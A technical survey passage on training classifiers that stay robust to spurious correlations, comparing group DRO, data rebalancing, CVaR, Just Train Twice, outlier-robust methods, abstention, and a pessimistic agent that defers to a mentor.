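Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, found that retraining gave a significant gain over average training only when its data were better balanced than the original training set. They varied the size of the minority groups from 5% to 100% of the size of the majority groups, separately for the two stages, and held the amount of data constant. The results did not support the kind of hypothesis they began with, that the gains come from the two-stage procedure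 rather than from balance. They had considered it because earlier work reported improvements even when the retraining data were as unbalanced as the training data.

### Is group DRO only a reweighting?

If group DRO amounts to training with suitable weights, a developer could set the weights directly. In their 2019 experiments, Sagawa and colleagues tried group reweighting, which they call upweighting. Worst-group accuracy was 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA, a few points below group DRO. On MultiNLI it was 64.8%, lower even than with training on the average loss. They attribute this to equal group weights overemphasising the rarest group at the expense of the others.

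Equal weights are only one choice, and for convex losses some choice always works. If every group loss $L_g$ is continuous and convex, and the set of allowed parameters is convex, closed and bounded, the order of the minimum over models and the maximum over group weights $q$ does not matter:

$$\min_\theta\max_q\sum_g q_gL_g(\theta)\;=\;\max_q\min_\theta\sum_g q_gL_g(\theta)\;=\;V.$$

Let $\theta^*$ solve the problem on the left, which is group DRO, and let $q^*$ solve the one in the middle. Then

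$$V=\min_\theta\sum_g q^*_gL_g(\theta)\;\le\;\sum_g q^*_gL_g(\theta^*)\;\le\;\max_g L_g(\theta^*)=V.$$

Both ends equal $V$, so everything between them also equals $V$. The group DRO model $\theta^*$ therefore minimises an ordinary weighted average with fixed weights $q^*$.

These weights need not be equal. Suppose a model has one parameter and two groups have losses $\theta^2$ and $0.5+(\theta-1)^2$. With equal weights, the best parameter is 0.5, and the losses are 0.25 and 0.75. Group DRO gives 0.75, where both losses are 0.5625. Reweighting gives the same parameter only if the first group has a weight of one quarter and the second, which is harder, has a weight of three quarters. Sagawa and colleagues note that, in general, finding the right weights requires solving the worst-case problem.

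For non-convex losses, there may be no weights that give the same solution as group DRO. Sagawa and colleagues give an example with two data points. One parameter setting has a loss of 0.6 on both points, and two others each have a loss of 0 on one point and 1 on the other. Group DRO selects the first setting because its worst loss is only 0.6. With equal weights, however, that setting has an average loss of 0.6, while the other two have 0.5. With unequal weights, the setting that fits the heavier point has an average loss below 0.5. Every reweighting therefore selects a setting with a worst loss of 1.

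Słowik and Bottou (2022), in *On Distributionally Robust Optimization and Data Rebalancing*, prove a weaker relation that holds for non-convex losses, as long as they are differentiable. At any local minimum of the worst-group loss, some weighted average of the group losses has a gradient of zero. If no such average existed, some direction would reduce every group's loss at once. A small step in that direction would also lower the worst-group loss, so the point would not be a local minimum.

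But a zero gradient can also mark a maximum. Słowik and Bottou use the losses $\tanh(1+w)$ and $\tanh(1-w)$, plus a tiny term that keeps the parameter $w$ from growing without bound. The larger of the two losses is lowest at $w=0$, where both are 0.76. Their average is also 0.76 there, but it falls in both directions and is about 0.12 at $w=2$, so gradient descent on the average would move away from the group DRO solution. Słowik and Bottou suspect that this rarely happens in very large networks, because training tends to follow paths where the loss is flat or curves upwards, but they say this needs more evidence.

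They also prove a converse, for a version of group DRO that makes allowance for hard groups:

$$\min_\theta\max_g\,\{L_g(\theta)-r_g\}.$$

Here $r_g$ is the loss the developer considers acceptable for group $g$. Any local minimum of a weighted average is a local minimum of this problem for some choice of $r_g$, so choosing weights and choosing acceptable losses are closely related ways to trade one group's loss against another's. Plain group DRO gives every group the same $r_g$, which is hard to defend if, say, one group consists of blurred photographs. Słowik and Bottou suggest setting $r_g$ to the lowest loss a model can reach on that group alone. In the one-parameter example, those losses are 0 and 0.5, and subtracting them moves the solution from 0.75 to 0.5, the same solution that equal weights give.

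### The exception of MultiNLI

MultiNLI remains the best evidence for group DRO over balancing, since group DRO reached 78.0% and the best balancing method reached 69.6%. Idrissi and colleagues conjecture that the correlation is too mild to warrant a remedy as strong as balancing. Only 7% of the pairs contain a negation word, so a network has to learn other features anyway. Group subsampling keeps only 9,126 of the 206,175 pairs, and group reweighting worked best when training stopped early, which has a similar effect. On this view, losing the data hurt more than breaking the correlation helped, whereas group DRO can shift the weights only as far as the losses require.

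DFR gives this some support, since it learns its features from all the data and uses balanced data only to train the last layer. Its 74.7% on MultiNLI closes more than half of the gap, although the comparison is between separate studies.

Lost data cannot be the whole explanation, because worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI fell as the groups approached equal size even when Hill and colleagues kept the amount of data constant. Equal weights seem wrong here, as in the one-parameter example. They raise the share of entailments with a negation word from 0.7% to 17%, which may be far more than necessary.

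### When balance helps, and how much is enough

Later work has asked which examples to balance and by how much. Idrissi and colleagues advised against class subsampling, which did worse overall than average training. LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, found that the effect depends on which class contains the rare groups. In Waterbirds, equalising the classes removes two thirds of the landbirds, leaving only about 56 of the 184 on water, and worst-group accuracy drops. In CelebA, it removes only people who are not blond, so the share of blond men rises from 0.9% to 2.9%, and worst-group accuracy improves.

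LaBonte and colleagues also found that class reweighting could collapse during long fine-tuning on CelebA and CivilComments, ending up no better than unbalanced training. They combined the two methods by discarding some of the larger class and reweighting what remained. This did better than either alone on Waterbirds and CivilComments, but not on CelebA. Zhang (2025) reports in *Group Robustness Under the Microscope* that, with this mixture, enlarging an image network from 3.4 million to 88 million parameters raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 69.2% to 81.1%. Without class balancing, a larger network could be less robust.

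For some attributes, balance makes almost no difference. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on datasets of fixed size and varied one subgroup's share from 0% to 100%. A chest X-ray model was equally accurate on older patients whether or not the fine-tuning data included any. But a skin-lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source if it had not trained on any of them.

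The explanation that Alloula and colleagues propose is how far apart the subgroups lie in the model's internal representation. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest difference, over all possible events, between the probabilities that the two subgroups' representations give to that event, among examples with the same label. For two last layers fitted to different mixes of the subgroups, they prove that

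$$|\Delta\text{Acc}_{\text{subgroup}}|\ \le\ 2\varepsilon+|\Delta\text{Acc}_{\text{overall}}|,$$

where $\Delta$ denotes the difference in accuracy between the two models. If the subgroups look alike inside the network, rebalancing them can do little. When they fine-tuned two large radiology models, balancing the data by imaging view or procedure raised subgroup accuracy by two or three points, while balancing by gender or ethnicity had little effect. Most of these attributes were not spurious features, so the finding bears only indirectly on cases like Waterbirds. It does give a developer a way to check, before paying for more data, whether a particular imbalance is likely to matter.

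Some unbalanced mixtures also work about as well as exact balance. In *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a mathematical model with one core and one spurious feature, each following a bell curve. They calculated the average accuracy over the four groups for about 118,000 training mixtures. The balanced mixture scored 92.1%, and a tenth of all the mixtures scored at least 91.8%. In experiments with real networks on four datasets, many unbalanced mixtures also did as well as the balanced one or better. If waterbirds on land are expensive to photograph, a developer may therefore be able to stop well short of equal numbers.

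Pan and colleagues use the slope of predicted accuracy to decide which group to enlarge next. In one test on a synthetic version of Waterbirds, duplicating examples until the groups were equal left worst-group accuracy at about 37%, no better than with the original data. Aiming for the mixture they had calculated raised it to 54%. They chose this starting point because their theory predicted a large difference there, so the usual benefit is probably smaller.

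A worst-case objective can also choose the weights for balancing. Qiao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions*, start from an ordinary network and retrain its last layer on examples without group labels, each with its own weight. A small set with group labels serves to adjust the weights. Slightly increasing the weight of example $i$ changes the loss on group $g$ of that set at the rate

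$$-\nabla L_g^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla\ell_i,$$

where $\nabla\ell_i$ is the gradient of the example's loss, $\nabla L_g$ is that of the group's loss, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the weighted training loss. The method raises the weights of examples that would reduce the loss on the groups doing worst, retrains the last layer, and repeats. Because only the last layer changes, the training problem is convex and the formula is exact. Qiao and colleagues report an average gain of 1.0 point in worst-group accuracy over the best earlier method that used the same number of group labels.

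## The case for worst-case training without group labels

All the main methods so far need someone to record the spurious feature, if only for part of the data. This can be expensive. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of CivilComments, where annotators have to mark every demographic identity that a comment mentions. Privacy concerns can also keep developers from storing people's demographic details, as Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong note in *Distributionally Robust Losses Against Mixture Covariate Shifts*. And developers cannot label a spurious feature they have not noticed.

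Some researchers therefore use the losses to find the worst case. A network that relies on the background has high losses on birds in the wrong setting, so training that emphasises high-loss examples should emphasise those birds even without group labels.

### The worst case within a divergence ball

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, argue for worst-case training without group labels in services such as speech recognition. Suppose a recogniser works badly for speakers with an uncommon accent. Some of them stop using it, so the next version trains on fewer recordings of that accent and works even worse for those who remain. The company often does not know its users' accents, in which case it cannot use group DRO.

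Hashimoto and colleagues instead let the opponent change the weight of each example separately, within a limit. The uncertainty set is a ball around the training distribution $P$:

$$\mathcal{Q}=\{Q : D_f(Q\,\|\,P)\le\delta\},\qquad D_f(Q\,\|\,P)=\mathbb{E}_P\big[f(q/p)\big].$$

The ratio $q/p$ is an example's weight under $Q$ relative to its weight under $P$, and $f$ is a convex function with $f(1)=0$. Hashimoto and colleagues use $f(t)=(t-1)^2$, which gives the chi-square divergence. This divergence equals the variance of the relative weights, so the radius $\delta$ limits how unequal they can be.

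The worst case over this ball has a simple formula. The weights average 1, so the reweighted loss exceeds the ordinary average by the covariance of weight and loss. A covariance is at most the product of the two standard deviations, and it reaches that limit when the weights rise in a straight line with the loss. As long as this doesn't make any weight negative,

$$\sup_{Q\in\mathcal{Q}}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]=\mathbb{E}_P[\ell]+\sqrt{\delta}\;\mathrm{sd}_P(\ell).$$

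Hashimoto and colleagues prove that if a group makes up a share $p$ of the population, the worst-case loss over a ball of radius $(1/p-1)^2$ is at least as high as that group's loss. Minimising this worst-case loss therefore lowers an upper bound on the loss of every group of that size or larger. The developer has to guess the size of the smallest group but doesn't need to know who is in it.

They tested the idea on an autocomplete system for tweets in African-American English and Standard American English. A thousand online workers each used one of ten versions of the system and reported how satisfied they were and whether they would keep using it. The researchers then simulated how the two groups of users would grow or shrink. Worst-case training raised the minority group's median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and its retention from 70% to 85%, but made results slightly worse for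 the majority.

### Conditional value at risk

Another common uncertainty set limits each weight separately. The opponent may multiply the weight of any example by at most $1/\alpha$, and does most damage by giving the full weight to the examples with the highest losses and none to the rest. The result is the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the mean loss of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of the examples:

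$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\theta)=\max_{w}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i\,\ell(\theta;x_i,y_i)\quad\text{subject to}\quad 0\le w_i\le\frac{1}{\alpha n},\ \ \sum_i w_i=1.$$

If eight of ten examples have a loss of 0.1 and the other two have losses of 1 and 3, the average loss is 0.48 and the CVaR at $\alpha=20\%$ is 2.

CVaR also gives an upper bound on the losses of unknown groups. To move all the weight onto a group with share $p$, the opponent has to multiply its members' weights by $1/p$. The rule allows this whenever $p$ is at least $\alpha$, so the CVaR is never lower than the loss of such a group. In Waterbirds, covering the smallest group, the 56 waterbirds on land, requires an $\alpha$ of about 1.2%. The CVaR is then the mean loss of the 56 examples with the highest losses, which may not be the examples in that group.

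### The objection from classification error

Hu, Niu and colleagues (2018), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, prove that this kind of pessimism can make no difference. Their first theorem concerns the 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. For any divergence ball, a classifier whose worst-case error is below 1 has a lower worst-case error than another classifier exactly when it has a lower ordinary error. The opponent can raise the error only by moving weight from correctly classified examples to misclassified ones, and all misclassified examples have the same loss, so the worst-case error depends only on how many there are.

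For CVaR, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *Boosted CVaR Classification*, give the relation explicitly:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=\min\Big\{1,\ \frac{\text{error}}{\alpha}\Big\}.$$

In the earlier example of two imaginary bird classifiers, the one that uses the background is wrong on 5% of the training images, so its worst-case error at $\alpha=10\%$ is 50%. The one that uses the bird is wrong on 10% of every group, so its worst-case error is 100%. Worst-case training without group labels therefore favors the classifier that uses the spurious feature, whereas group DRO favors the one that uses the bird. Changing $\alpha$ does not help, because both classifiers have a worst-case error of 100% when $\alpha$ is 5% or below, and the background classifier has the lower error at any higher value.

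The ceiling on group losses fails to prevent this because it is much tighter for one classifier than for the other. At $\alpha=5\%$, the ceiling is 100% for both. This matches the background classifier's true error on both conflicting groups, but the bird classifier's true error is only 10% in every group. The bird classifier's ceiling is still 100% because the opponent can gather mistakes from across the real groups into an imaginary group that contains only mistakes.

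Networks train on a smooth surrogate such as the logistic loss, because the 0-1 loss has no useful gradient. Hu and colleagues prove two theorems for that case. The first assumes unlimited data and a model that can represent any function. Under those assumptions, worst-case training has a solution that makes the same predictions as the best possible classifier for the training distribution, which average training would also find. The second theorem covers binary classification with limited models and finite data. It shows that average training with a steeper loss could converge to any solution that worst-case training converges to. A steeper loss puts more weight on examples whose loss is already high, as the exponential loss does compared with the logistic. On this account, worst-case training over a divergence ball is average training with a loss that is more sensitive to outliers.

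Using a surrogate loss may change little, as the bird classifiers show. Suppose each classifier states one fixed confidence for all its answers, chosen to minimise the CVaR of the logarithmic loss at $\alpha=20\%$. The background classifier is wrong on a quarter of its worst fifth of images, so its best confidence is 75% and its CVaR is 0.56. The bird classifier is wrong on half of its worst fifth, so its best confidence is 50% and its CVaR is 0.69, which is again worse than the background classifier's.

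Even so, the theorem about steeper losses doesn't rule out a benefit from worst-case training, because a steeper loss can lead to a different compromise when a model is too simple to fit everything. Hashimoto and colleagues simulated a linear classifier that retrains repeatedly on two groups of users, where one boundary works well for both. Average training drifted towards one group and lost the other. Training with the chi-square ball kept accuracy on the minority at about 75%, even when it made up only 1% of the data. They accept that the ceiling can be loose for the 0-1 loss, but say it is still valid and becomes tight when losses vary much more between groups than within them. This may partly explain the autocomplete result, since a language model's loss is graded and a dialect can raise it for a whole group.

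Holland (2024), in *Criterion Collapse and Loss Distribution Control*, shows that the problem extends well beyond divergence balls. For the 0-1 loss, minimising the ordinary error also minimises every quantile of the loss and the tilted risk

$$\frac{1}{\gamma}\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\gamma\ell}\big].$$

Apart from a constant, this is the softened group DRO objective with equally weighted examples in place of groups. Group DRO therefore favors the bird because it first averages the loss within each group, not because of the exponential weighting.

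Zhai and colleagues avoid this problem without groups by choosing at random among several classifiers. They take five classifiers that are each 90% accurate, with every example classified correctly by at least four. The expected error on any example is then at most 20%, so the CVaR at $\alpha=10\%$ falls from 100% to 20%, while average accuracy stays at 90%. If five bird classifiers erred on different images like this, their mixture would have a lower CVaR than the background classifier's 50%. Five background classifiers would all fail on the same 240 images, so mixing them would gain nothing. The method therefore favours the core feature only if classifiers that use it err on different images, but all five may misclassify a bird half hidden by reeds.

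### Adding structure to the uncertainty set

Hu and colleagues attribute the problem to the opponent's freedom to pick out single examples by their loss. Their remedy is to have the developer divide the data into categories and to require equal weights within each category. The divergence ball then limits only how far the mixture of categories can change. If the ball is large enough to contain every mixture, the method is group DRO.

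The formula for the chi-square ball still applies, with the standard deviation taken across groups instead of examples. The table compares the two classifiers at radius $\delta=0.5$.

| Measure | Background classifier | Bird classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Average error | 5% | 10% |
| CVaR at $\alpha=10\%$ | 50% | 100% |
| Chi-square ball over single examples | 20% | 31% |
| Chi-square ball over the four groups | 20% | 10% |

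The bird classifier scores better than the background classifier only in the last row. The background classifier scores the same in both chi-square rows because its errors make up entire groups, so the restriction does not weaken the opponent. The bird classifier has the same error rate in every group, so changing the mixture of groups cannot raise its overall error.

Hu and colleagues tested linear models on eight datasets, using either the classes or finer subcategories as the groups, which gave twelve comparisons. They measured the worst-case error over mixtures of these groups. The structured method had the lowest error in eleven comparisons and tied with average training in the other. The unstructured ball did worse than average training in nine. On a dataset of printed capital letters with the classes as groups, the worst-case error was 36.6% for average training, 34.7% for the unstructured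 ball and 22.5% for the structured method. The structured method's ordinary error was higher, at 19.3% against 14.3%. The structured method was bound to have some advantage in worst-case error, since it trained for the same shifts that the test measured.

Duchi and colleagues propose restricting the opponent without naming groups, by letting it change the mix of inputs but not the probability of each label given the input. The opponent must then weight each input by its expected loss over the possible labels, so it cannot single out points with unlucky labels. Their example fits a line through the origin to two groups of points, a noiseless group on the left with 15% of the points and a very noisy group on the right with 85%. Average training fits the right-hand group. Worst-case training over single points also concentrates on the right, where the noise produces the largest errors. Only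 the restricted version finds a line that fits both groups about equally well.

This restriction has no effect on Waterbirds by itself, because each photograph has one correct label and so the expected loss of an input is the same as its loss. Duchi and colleagues also require similar inputs to have similar weights, by limiting how fast the weights can vary from one input to the next. The developer then doesn't have to name groups, but does have to define what makes two photographs similar.

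### Just Train Twice

Liu and colleagues take the groups from the mistakes of another model. Their method, Just Train Twice, has four steps:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way, but stop after a limited number $T$ of passes through the data.
2. Collect every training example that this network misclassifies into an error set $E$.
3. Build a new training set in which each example in $E$ appears $\lambda$ times and every other example once.
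4. Train a second network on the new set in the ordinary way.

The second network minimises

$$\lambda\sum_{(x,y)\in E}\ell(\theta;x,y)+\sum_{(x,y)\notin E}\ell(\theta;x,y).$$

The theorem of Hu and colleagues does not apply, because the weights depend on the first network's errors and stay fixed while the second network trains. Suppose the first network uses only the background, so that $E$ consists of the 240 conflicting images. The bird classifier is still wrong on 10% of the reweighted data. The background classifier's error rises from 5% to 34.5% at $\lambda=10$, and it exceeds the bird classifier's error for any $\lambda$ above about 2.1.

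The method therefore assumes that the first network learns the spurious feature and has not yet learned the core one. If the first network relied on the bird instead, $E$ would contain scattered mistakes. Only 5% of those images would have conflicting backgrounds, the same share as in the whole training set, and extra copies of the images in $E$ would raise only the bird classifier's error. *Let Samples Sing in Chorus* (2026) raises a similar concern, that a first model's errors may reflect ordinary difficulty or noise.

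LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, prove that the assumption holds in one setting. Their inputs are long strings of values, each +1 or −1. The label depends on whether the first two values differ, so learning this core feature requires combining two values. The spurious feature is the third value alone, which usually matches the label. A two-layer network learns the spurious feature first, and exponentially fast. If the share of examples where the third value conflicts with the label shrinks towards zero as the strings get longer, accuracy approaches 100% on the matching examples and 0% on the conflicting ones, so the error set would be almost exactly the minority. This happens even with about as much data as the network would need to learn the core feature on its own.

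LaBonte and Muthukumar have preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the core feature too when the share of conflicting examples stays constant. The first stage then has to stop after the network learns the spurious feature but before it learns the core one. On Waterbirds, Liu and colleagues got high worst-group accuracy when the first stage lasted 40 to 60 passes over the training data, and lower accuracy when it was much shorter or longer. A network that trains too long can fit every example and leave the error set empty.

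The table gives worst-group accuracy in experiments by Liu and colleagues. The first three methods use no group labels in training, but the researchers chose the settings for all of them using validation data with group labels.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average training | 72.6% | 47.2% | 67.9% | 57.4% |
| CVaR | 75.9% | 64.4% | 68.0% | 60.5% |
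| Just Train Twice | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 69.3% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |

Just Train Twice closed between 48% (MultiNLI) and 95% (CivilComments) of the gap between average training and group DRO, but lowered average accuracy by about four points. Its gains on images look smaller when compared with the better-tuned average training of Idrissi and colleagues, which came within 1.5 points of Just Train Twice on both image datasets. On text, Just Train Twice beat that baseline by 5 points on MultiNLI and 8 on CivilComments.

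The error sets also included examples that fit the spurious correlation. In Waterbirds, the error set contained 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, but they made up only 19% of it. The rates Liu and colleagues report imply that about 27% of the set were landbirds on water and more than half were waterbirds on water, whose backgrounds match. Liu and colleagues think the set included these matching images because waterbirds are the rarer class. Removing them cut worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%, so part of the benefit seems to come from balancing the classes. Replacing every image in the set with a random one from the same group left accuracy almost unchanged at 86%, which suggests that the mix of groups matters, not the particular images.

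CVaR did much worse, although it also emphasises examples with high losses. One difference is that it reselects them at every step. At the best setting for Waterbirds, the high-loss set at times contained as few as 20% of the waterbirds on land. Liu and colleagues then changed their own method to recompute the error set during the second stage. Worst-group accuracy was 77.1% when they recomputed it every 10 passes, 72.1% for every 20, 86.8% for every 30 and 88.6% for every 50. They leave the cause open, but a plausible one is that examples drop out of the set as soon as the network fits them, which removes the pressure to use the bird.

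### Outliers and wrong labels

A photograph of a landbird labelled "waterbird" has a high loss under any model that recognises birds, and the loss grows as the model becomes more confident. An opponent that can weight single examples will therefore give it a large weight. If 2% of the labels in Waterbirds were wrong, a perfect bird classifier would disagree with the labels on 96 training images, and the 56 images with the highest losses would all be mislabelled. Averaging within large groups reduces the problem, since wrong labels on 2% of the 3,498 landbirds on land would raise that group's measured error by only two percentage points.

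*DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) tested how much this matters on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether offenders will reoffend. CVaR and the chi-square ball both did worse than average training, and their accuracy jumped up and down during training. The researchers then removed the 200 training examples with the highest loss, retrained, and repeated this until 1,000 of the 5,049 examples were gone. On the remaining data, both worst-case methods became stable and accurate. When they flipped 20% of the remaining labels at random, performance dropped slightly with average training and severely with the worst-case methods.

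The proposed remedy, DORO, ignores the small fraction $\varepsilon$ of examples with the highest losses and takes the worst case over the rest. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Dataset | Average training | CVaR | CVaR with DORO |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 68.8% | 68.2% | 69.1% |
| CelebA | 53.9% | 66.4% | 72.2% |
| CivilComments | 64.6% | 63.9% | 68.0% |

The improvement over CVaR is clearest on CelebA. On CivilComments the confidence intervals of all three methods overlap.

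Hashimoto and colleagues had warned that outliers can look just like a minority group, and left open whether a method could protect unknown groups and resist outliers at once. The *DORO* paper argues that one can, but its method may also ignore minority examples. In Waterbirds, the 1% of images with the highest loss is 48 images, and early in training many of those could be among the 56 waterbirds on land. The best $\alpha$ on CelebA was also about 25%, while the smallest group makes up about 0.8% of the data. At that setting, the upper bound on group losses no longer covers the smallest groups, so only experiments support the method there.

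Just Train Twice has the same weakness. Suppose 10% of the labels in Waterbirds were wrong and the first network read only the background. The error set would contain 216 images whose backgrounds conflict with the bird and about 456 whose backgrounds match the bird but whose labels are wrong. *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading* (2024) explains why a loss designed to resist noise does not solve this. A robust first model predicts the correct class for mislabeled examples, which puts them in the error set.

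One response to wrong labels is to correct them before retraining, using the labels of similar examples. Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, find that a method of this kind performs worse when the wrong labels are concentrated in the small groups. They choose training weights by comparing images with a reference set instead of using losses. They build this set from validation images, giving the rare groups most of the weight, and compare it with the training images of the same class in the feature space of a pretrained network. The comparison finds how to transform the training set into the reference set with the least total movement in that space, and each training image gets a score $f_i$ for how much extra weight on it would add to the total. Its weight in training is proportional to $e^{-f_i/\tau}$,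 where a smaller $\tau$ makes the weights more unequal. A landbird mislabelled as a waterbird resembles few of the waterbirds in the reference set, so it gets a low weight even if its loss is high. Jo and colleagues report better worst-group accuracy than earlier methods under both evenly spread and concentrated noise, but they need group labels for the reference set.

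## The case for pessimism about which explanation is right

The methods so far all change how much some training examples count, which cannot help when the correlation is complete, as in the 4,555 matching Waterbirds images. Lee and colleagues point to a medical case that comes close. Chest X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung often show the thin drain that doctors use to treat it. A model that relies on the drain can do well in training and then miss the condition in patients who have not yet been treated.

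A single model trained on such data settles on one explanation without evidence for it, whereas a pessimistic learner prepares for the worst of all those that fit. Lee and colleagues define the explanations that fit as the near-optimal set

$$\mathcal{F}_\varepsilon=\{g : L(g)\le\varepsilon\},$$

where $L$ is the expected loss on data like the training set and $\varepsilon$ is a small tolerance. The pessimistic learner then looks for the model $h$ that solves

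$$\min_{h}\ \max_{g\in\mathcal{F}_\varepsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\ell(h(x),g(x))\big].$$

The expectation is over new inputs. They need no labels, because each explanation $g$ supplies its own.

### Classifiers that hedge or abstain

In 2014, Liu and Ziebart, in *Robust Classification Under Sample Selection Bias*, solved a version of this problem for classifiers that answer with probabilities. The classifier chooses label probabilities for the new inputs to minimise the logarithmic loss, and an opponent chooses the true label probabilities to maximise it. The opponent has to match certain statistics of the labelled data, such as the average of each input feature among the positive examples. With two classes, the best classifier has the log-odds

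$$\log\frac{\hat P(1\mid x)}{\hat P(0\mid x)}=\frac{P_{\text{train}}(x)}{P_{\text{new}}(x)}\;\theta\cdot\big(f(x,1)-f(x,0)\big).$$

Here $f$ lists the features whose statistics the opponent must match, and $\theta$ contains their weights. The ratio in front is how common the input was in training divided by how common it is in the new data. If the rest of the expression equals 4, the classifier is 98% confident at a ratio of 1, 73% confident at a ratio of one quarter, and 50% confident at a ratio of zero. It therefore gives even odds on a cow in the desert if the training data contained nothing like it, whereas ordinary logistic regression would extrapolate the pattern it learned and could be very confident.

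Liu and Ziebart prove that reweighting the training examples to resemble the new data is a special case of their method, one that assumes the reweighted statistics hold in the new data. They consider this a strong assumption, and warn that a few examples with huge weights can determine the result when the training and new data have very different distributions. Their method needs an estimate of the ratio between the two densities, which is much harder to get for photographs than for a table with a few columns.

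Ziebart's slides, *Pessimism is Great for Machine Learning!*, contrast this approach with average training. Average training replaces the 0-1 loss with a smooth surrogate, so it minimises an approximate loss on exact data. Pessimistic training can minimise the exact loss, but on approximate data, because the opponent chooses the labels. With the logarithmic loss, the two sometimes coincide.

Even odds on a cow in the desert are of little use to someone who needs an answer, so it may be better to pass the image to a person. In 2021, Kalai and Kanade, in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, gave each abstention a fixed cost $c$, compared with 1 for an error. Their method fits a classifier $h$ to the labelled data and then chooses the probability $a_i$ of abstaining on each of $n$ new inputs:

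$$\min_{a\in[0,1]^n}\ \max_{g\in V}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(a_i\,c+(1-a_i)\,\mathbf{1}[h(x_i)\ne g(x_i)]\Big).$$

$V$ is the set of classifiers that fit every labelled example. Suppose $V$ contains only the background rule and the bird rule, which disagree on half of the new images. Suppose also that $h$ uses the background rule and that abstaining on an image gives a loss of 0.1. If $h$ answers every time, its average loss is 0.5 if the bird rule is right. Abstaining on the images where the rules disagree reduces that to 0.05, and the loss is the same if the background rule is right.

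Kalai and Kanade warn that the seemingly simpler rule of abstaining wherever two classifiers in $V$ disagree can mean abstaining on everything, even when the new data are just like the training data. For example, $V$ might contain, for each new image, a classifier that agrees with $h$ on everything except that image. Every image is then disputed, but whichever classifier is right, $h$ is wrong on at most one image in $n$. Kalai and Kanade's rule compares whole explanations, so it would answer in this case.

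They prove that the expected loss is at most

$$c\,\lVert P-Q\rVert_{\text{TV}}+\frac{2d\log_2 3n}{n}.$$

The total variation distance $\lVert P-Q\rVert_{\text{TV}}$ measures how much the training distribution $P$ differs from the new distribution $Q$, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The number $d$ measures how rich the class of classifiers is. In the bird example, the distance is 0.5 if the matching images look like those in training, so the first term is the 0.05 calculated above. The second term would be present even if $P$ and $Q$ were identical, and it shrinks as the amount of data grows.

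### An agent that assumes the worst of its world-models

An agent that acts over time has more ways to go wrong, and its designers may be unable to list them. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an idealised agent for this situation. It has a large collection of world-models, each of which predicts observations and rewards from the history so far. It gives each model a probability and updates these by Bayes' rule. Each step works as follows:

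1. Rank the world-models by probability and keep the most probable ones until their total exceeds a threshold $\beta$.
2. For every policy (way of behaving), calculate the expected future reward in each of these models and take the lowest.
3. Find the policy for which this lowest value is highest.
4. Either follow that policy or let a mentor choose the action. The mentor may be a person or a policy that the designers trust.

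The parameter $\beta$ sets the degree of pessimism. Here is an invented example with four world-models and two plans.

| World-model | Probability | Reward of a new plan | Reward of the usual plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.07 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| D | 0.03 | 0 | 0 |

An agent that maximises expected reward chooses the new plan, which has an expected reward of 0.80, compared with 0.49 for the usual plan. At $\beta=0.85$ the pessimistic agent considers only A and B, and also chooses the new plan. At $\beta=0.95$ it includes C, which lowers the new plan's worst case to 0.1, so it chooses the usual plan. At $\beta=0.98$ it also includes D. Both plans then have a worst case of zero, so the agent leaves the decision to the mentor.

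The agent has a mentor because a pessimist avoids trying things, and so might never learn that an action is harmless. To decide whether to defer to the mentor, the agent draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their probabilities, and calculates how much reward that mentor would earn in that world. It defers if that reward exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random positive margin, or if its worst-case value is zero.

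Cohen and Hutter prove three main results, assuming that the true world and the mentor's true policy are among the models. In the long run, the agent's policy earns at least as much as the mentor's. The probability of asking the mentor goes to zero. And for any event $E$ that has never happened, the chance that the agent will be the one to cause it first is at most

$$\frac{1-\beta}{w(\mu_E)}.$$

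Here $\mu_E$ is a world-model that matches the true world $\mu$ until $E$ happens and then predicts zero reward forever, and $w(\mu_E)$ is its initial probability.

The proof relies on a complete correlation. Until $E$ happens, $\mu$ and $\mu_E$ make identical predictions, so no observation can change the ratio of their probabilities. The probability of the true model is also unlikely to fall far. For instance, the chance that it ever drops to a hundredth of its initial value is at most 1%. If $\beta$ is close enough to 1, $\mu_E$ therefore stays among the models the agent considers. Any plan that would immediately cause $E$ then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent chooses another plan or defers.

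The designers only need an upper limit on the computation it takes to determine whether $E$ has happened, so that they can make the collection of models large enough to include $\mu_E$. They do not have to describe $E$, or even be able to recognise it when it happens.

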